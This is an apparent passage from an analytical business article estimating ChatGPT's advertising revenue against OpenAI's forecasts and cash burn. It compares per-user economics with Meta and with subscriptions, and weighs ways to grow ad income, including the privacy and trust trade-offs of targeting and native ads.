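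EMARKETER's forecast is much lower than OpenAI's. It expects advertisers to spend $5.41 billion on all AI chatbots in the United States in 2030. If so, almost 95 percent of the $100 billion OpenAI forecasts would have to come from other countries, which isn't plausible. But EMARKETER's forecast also looks too low, because by December 2026 ChatGPT's ads alone, including those abroad, were already earning at an annual rate of more than half that $5.41 billion.

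Ad revenue doubled about every seven weeks between March and August, then took about twelve weeks to double again. To meet the forecast of $11 billion for 2027, revenue would have to keep doubling every three to four months, depending on how far it falls after the holidays. That would be slower growth than in 2026, but from a much larger base and with fewer new countries left to add.

If OpenAI's ads earned $3 billion in 2027 instead of $11 billion, the company would be $8 billion short, a fifth of the $40 billion it expects to burn that year. This assumes that its current forecast still includes the $11 billion.

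### Small change next to the burn

At the December pace, ads bring in about 6 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion. A full year at that pace would cover less than 7 percent of the 2026 burn, even if the ads cost nothing to run. But December's pace was the highest of the year, and the ads probably earned only $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion in 2026, about 2 percent of the burn.

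In June, Dugan said that ad revenue would "subsidize and grow access to information", Semafor reported. At the December pace, ads would bring in $3 billion a year, or about $2.70 for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly ChatGPT users who don't pay. The average free user cost OpenAI around $5 in inference in 2025. If that cost hasn't changed much and the December pace lasts, ads could pay for about half of the free service.

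| Dollars per user per year | |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads at the December 2026 pace | 2.70 |
| Inference for a free user in 2025 | about 5 |
| Extra revenue per free user needed to cover the 2026 burn | about 41 |
| ChatGPT ads in 2030, as forecast | nearly 60 |
| Meta's current revenue | about 60 |
| Go subscription in the United States | 96 |

The Meta figure comes from Drecksler. Meta divides its revenue by the number of daily users of its apps, so the figure would be lower if it counted weekly users, as OpenAI does. Google doesn't publish revenue per user.

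To cover its 2026 cash burn with ads, OpenAI would have to earn most of what Meta earns from each user, and Meta has been selling ads for about two decades. One American Go subscriber brings in as much as the ads shown to 35 free users. So for now, at least in rich countries, OpenAI earns far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing that person ads. In countries where few people can afford a subscription, ads may be the only way to earn much from most users.

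### What would have to grow

Ad revenue depends on how many people see ads, how many ads each person sees and how much advertisers pay per view. GrowthLine's campaign cost about $55 per thousand views, and one described in Stacked Marketer cost about $42. At $50 per thousand, earning $3 billion a year would take 60 billion views, or roughly one a week for each free user.

Covering the 2026 burn as well would take about 960 billion ad views a year at the same price, or 2.6 billion a day. That is more than two a day for every free user, including people who open ChatGPT only once a week, and slightly more than the 2.5 billion messages people were sending each day in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT has more users now, but OpenAI would still have to put ads in a large share of conversations. More realistically, it would try to increase all three factors, and each would have to grow about two and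 a half times.

Reaching more people by entering new countries is the safest of these options for users' trust. But advertisers usually pay less to reach people in poorer countries, where much of ChatGPT's growth is. OpenAI could also allow ads in conversations about health or politics. Some advertisers would pay a lot for those ads, but allowing them would remove one of the protections OpenAI promised at the start.

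OpenAI could easily show more ads in each conversation, but users would probably notice. People who find the ads annoying can switch to Claude, which has none, or to another free chatbot. Advertisers might also pay less per view, because people tend to ignore ads when they see too many.

Higher prices could increase ad revenue the most. If people clicked on ChatGPT's ads as often as they click on Google's search ads, OpenAI could earn about seven times as much from the same number of views. But ChatGPT usually answers people directly, so they have less reason to click than people using a search engine to find a page.

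OpenAI could try to raise the click rate by targeting ads more precisely, but it would have to use more of the personal things people tell ChatGPT. It also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. Native ads usually resemble the material around them, and the more an ad resembles ChatGPT's answers, the harder it is for users to tell them apart.
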